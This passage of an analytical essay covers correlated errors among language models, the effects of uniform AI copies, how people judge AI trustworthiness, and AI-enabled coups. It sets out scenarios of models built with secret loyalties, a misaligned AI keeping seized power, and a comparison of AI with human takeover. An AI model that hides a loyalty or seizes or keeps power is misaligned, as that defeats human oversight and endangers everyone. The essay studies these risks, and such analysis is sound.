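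Some models do err differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The deviations of most models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones.

Variety of this kind can improve a group's judgement. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined the forecasts of 15 models about events that happened after their training. A weighted combination did better than a plain average or any single model, and it tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', even if those models were inaccurate. But the gain was modest, since the best combination had an average squared error of 0.241 and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

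All these studies concern errors about facts or the quality of answers, so applying them to values is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is fairly safe for exact copies, since a flaw in the weights is present in every copy. For models from different companies, the correlations suggest that having several suppliers protects people less than the number of suppliers implies.

### When uniformity helps

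Correlation affects how widely results scatter around the average, but it doesn't change the average. If developers succeed in giving a model good values, every copy will have them, and there will be no malicious minority. Suppose that any agent, human or artificial, has a 1.2% chance of being malicious, the lower of the two estimates for psychopathy among adults. A group of 1,000 independent agents will contain about twelve malicious ones on average, with about a one in 175,000 chance of containing none. A group of 1,000 exact copies has a 98.8% chance of containing none and a 1.2% chance of being entirely malicious.

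Which group is safer depends on the kind of harm. If one malicious agent could cause a catastrophe alone, for example by releasing a dangerous virus, the copies are much safer. If a catastrophe requires many agents to act together, the varied group is safer, because its twelve malicious members would need help from people who might refuse or report them.

Uniformity also makes faults easier to correct. A developer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them and can correct them together, which nobody can do with 1,000 people. But a fault the tests miss can appear in every copy at once when the circumstances that trigger it arise.

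Uniformity within a group can also help or harm people outside it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because competent human recruiters would also agree about many unsuitable applicants. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which uniform hiring benefits applicants on average, because a similar number get jobs and those with offers have more choice.

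### Judging minds unlike our own

Distrust of AI may also come from how people judge one another. Someone who hears a friend promise to keep a secret can guess what the friend is thinking and feeling, because they know what it is like to make a promise and feel ashamed of breaking it. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy, which holds that other people presumably have similar minds because they have similar bodies and behave in similar ways. Carlsmith lists what humans have in common, including bodies, genes, brain design and the way they absorb a culture, and notes that these similarities don't extend to AI.

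A language model's words are weaker evidence of this kind. A model that writes "I would never lie to you" has learned from many people who wrote such things, and its developers have probably rewarded it for sounding trustworthy. It may also be honest, but the analogy assumes that the same words come from the same sort of process, which is in doubt.

People also rely on long experience. Most adults have learned which of their friends exaggerate, and societies have developed contracts, references, audits and courts to deal with those who cheat. Carlsmith describes the human case as rich in history and "hard-won-heuristics".

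Experience with AI is short but extensive, and it can provide more evidence about whether an AI will betray people than anyone has about a friend. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A million conversations without a betrayal would therefore put the rate below three in a million, provided that someone would have noticed a betrayal.

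But the figure applies only to conversations like those million. If a friend has kept small promises for twenty years, that is some evidence that they will keep large ones, because adults' characters are fairly stable and we can see from other people how the two go together. Researchers have not established a similar link for language models. Developers also replace models often, and one model's good record may not carry over to the next.

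If this is where the distrust comes from, it is more about uncertainty than about how far an AI's values are from human ones. A person could think an AI's values are probably closer to their own than a stranger's, and still choose the stranger to look after their children, because they have a better idea of how bad the stranger is likely to be.

Trust in people is sometimes misplaced. Marti and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their concepts, and con artists rely on their victims assuming that everyone feels shame. Analogy with people can also lead someone to trust AI too much, because a friendly, fluent chatbot can seem as trustworthy as a friendly person. Unfamiliar minds are hard to judge, which gives a careful person a reason to be warier of AI than of people, but this doesn't explain the fears of someone who already finds chatbots easy to read.

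### When a person could hold the power

If power explains much of the worry, people should also worry about a person's values when that person could gain unchecked power, and they do. Voters scrutinise a presidential candidate's character far more closely than a plumber's, and many constitutions limit terms of office and divide authority so that citizens don't have to rely on a ruler's goodness.

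Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* applies this concern to advanced AI. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using AI systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and Forethought thinks established democracies are also at risk.

A summary of *AI-enabled coups* on a forum explains which check would disappear. Today even dictators depend on other people, because an army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could remove this dependence:

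- Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard for others to detect.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems.

When 100,000 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, some will refuse even if most obey, and their refusal may spread. If 100,000 copies of one model receive that order in the same circumstances, practically all will refuse or practically none will. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would therefore be a stronger safeguard than a human army, and a model with a secret loyalty would be a much weaker one.

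Whether a human or an AI ruler would be worse is disputed. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note that Forethought labels as rough, Davidson (2025) argued that a human might be. Humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and Davidson considers current models nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution and experience have taught humans to be selfish and often reward them for immoral behaviour, while developers can choose training data that encourages good conduct. Davidson accepts that future models will probably have more training for economically useful work, which could make them less nice.

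The kindness of current models is limited evidence of how they would behave with great power, because they show it mostly in conversations where they have little power. Most evidence about people has the same limit, but history has many examples of people who gained great power, and there are none yet for AI.

The comparison also changes once a takeover has happened, because the takeover is evidence about whoever carried it out. An AI takeover would suggest that developers had failed to align the system, which might then have very strange goals. A human takeover would suggest a ruler with the "dark triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The forum thread on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes an argument that this evidence counts more heavily against AI, because people are much less certain what an AI's values would be.

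Suppose, as an invented example, that the goodness of human values has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that AI values have a higher average, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 3 because so little is known about them. If only agents below −1 would seize power, the average human usurper would be at −1.5 and the average AI usurper at −2.9. If the AI standard deviation were also 1, the average AI usurper would be at −1.4, slightly better than the human. Someone can therefore expect AI systems to have better values than people on average and still prefer a human takeover to an AI one.

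The example assumes the same threshold for both, which may be unfair to AI. People who seize countries are extreme even among ambitious people, whereas an AI might take power because it misunderstood an instruction. The worst outcomes also differ. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, which few human rulers would want, but a cruel human might deliberately inflict suffering that an indifferent AI would have no reason to cause. When *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was posted on another forum, a commenter recalled that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often discussed the question, and that several forum members had concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also pointed out that Davidson claims in the title only that human takeover "might" be worse.

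A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the task and couldn't easily use other humans to control it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the AI handed the power over as instructed, that would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it, at least with the person giving the orders.
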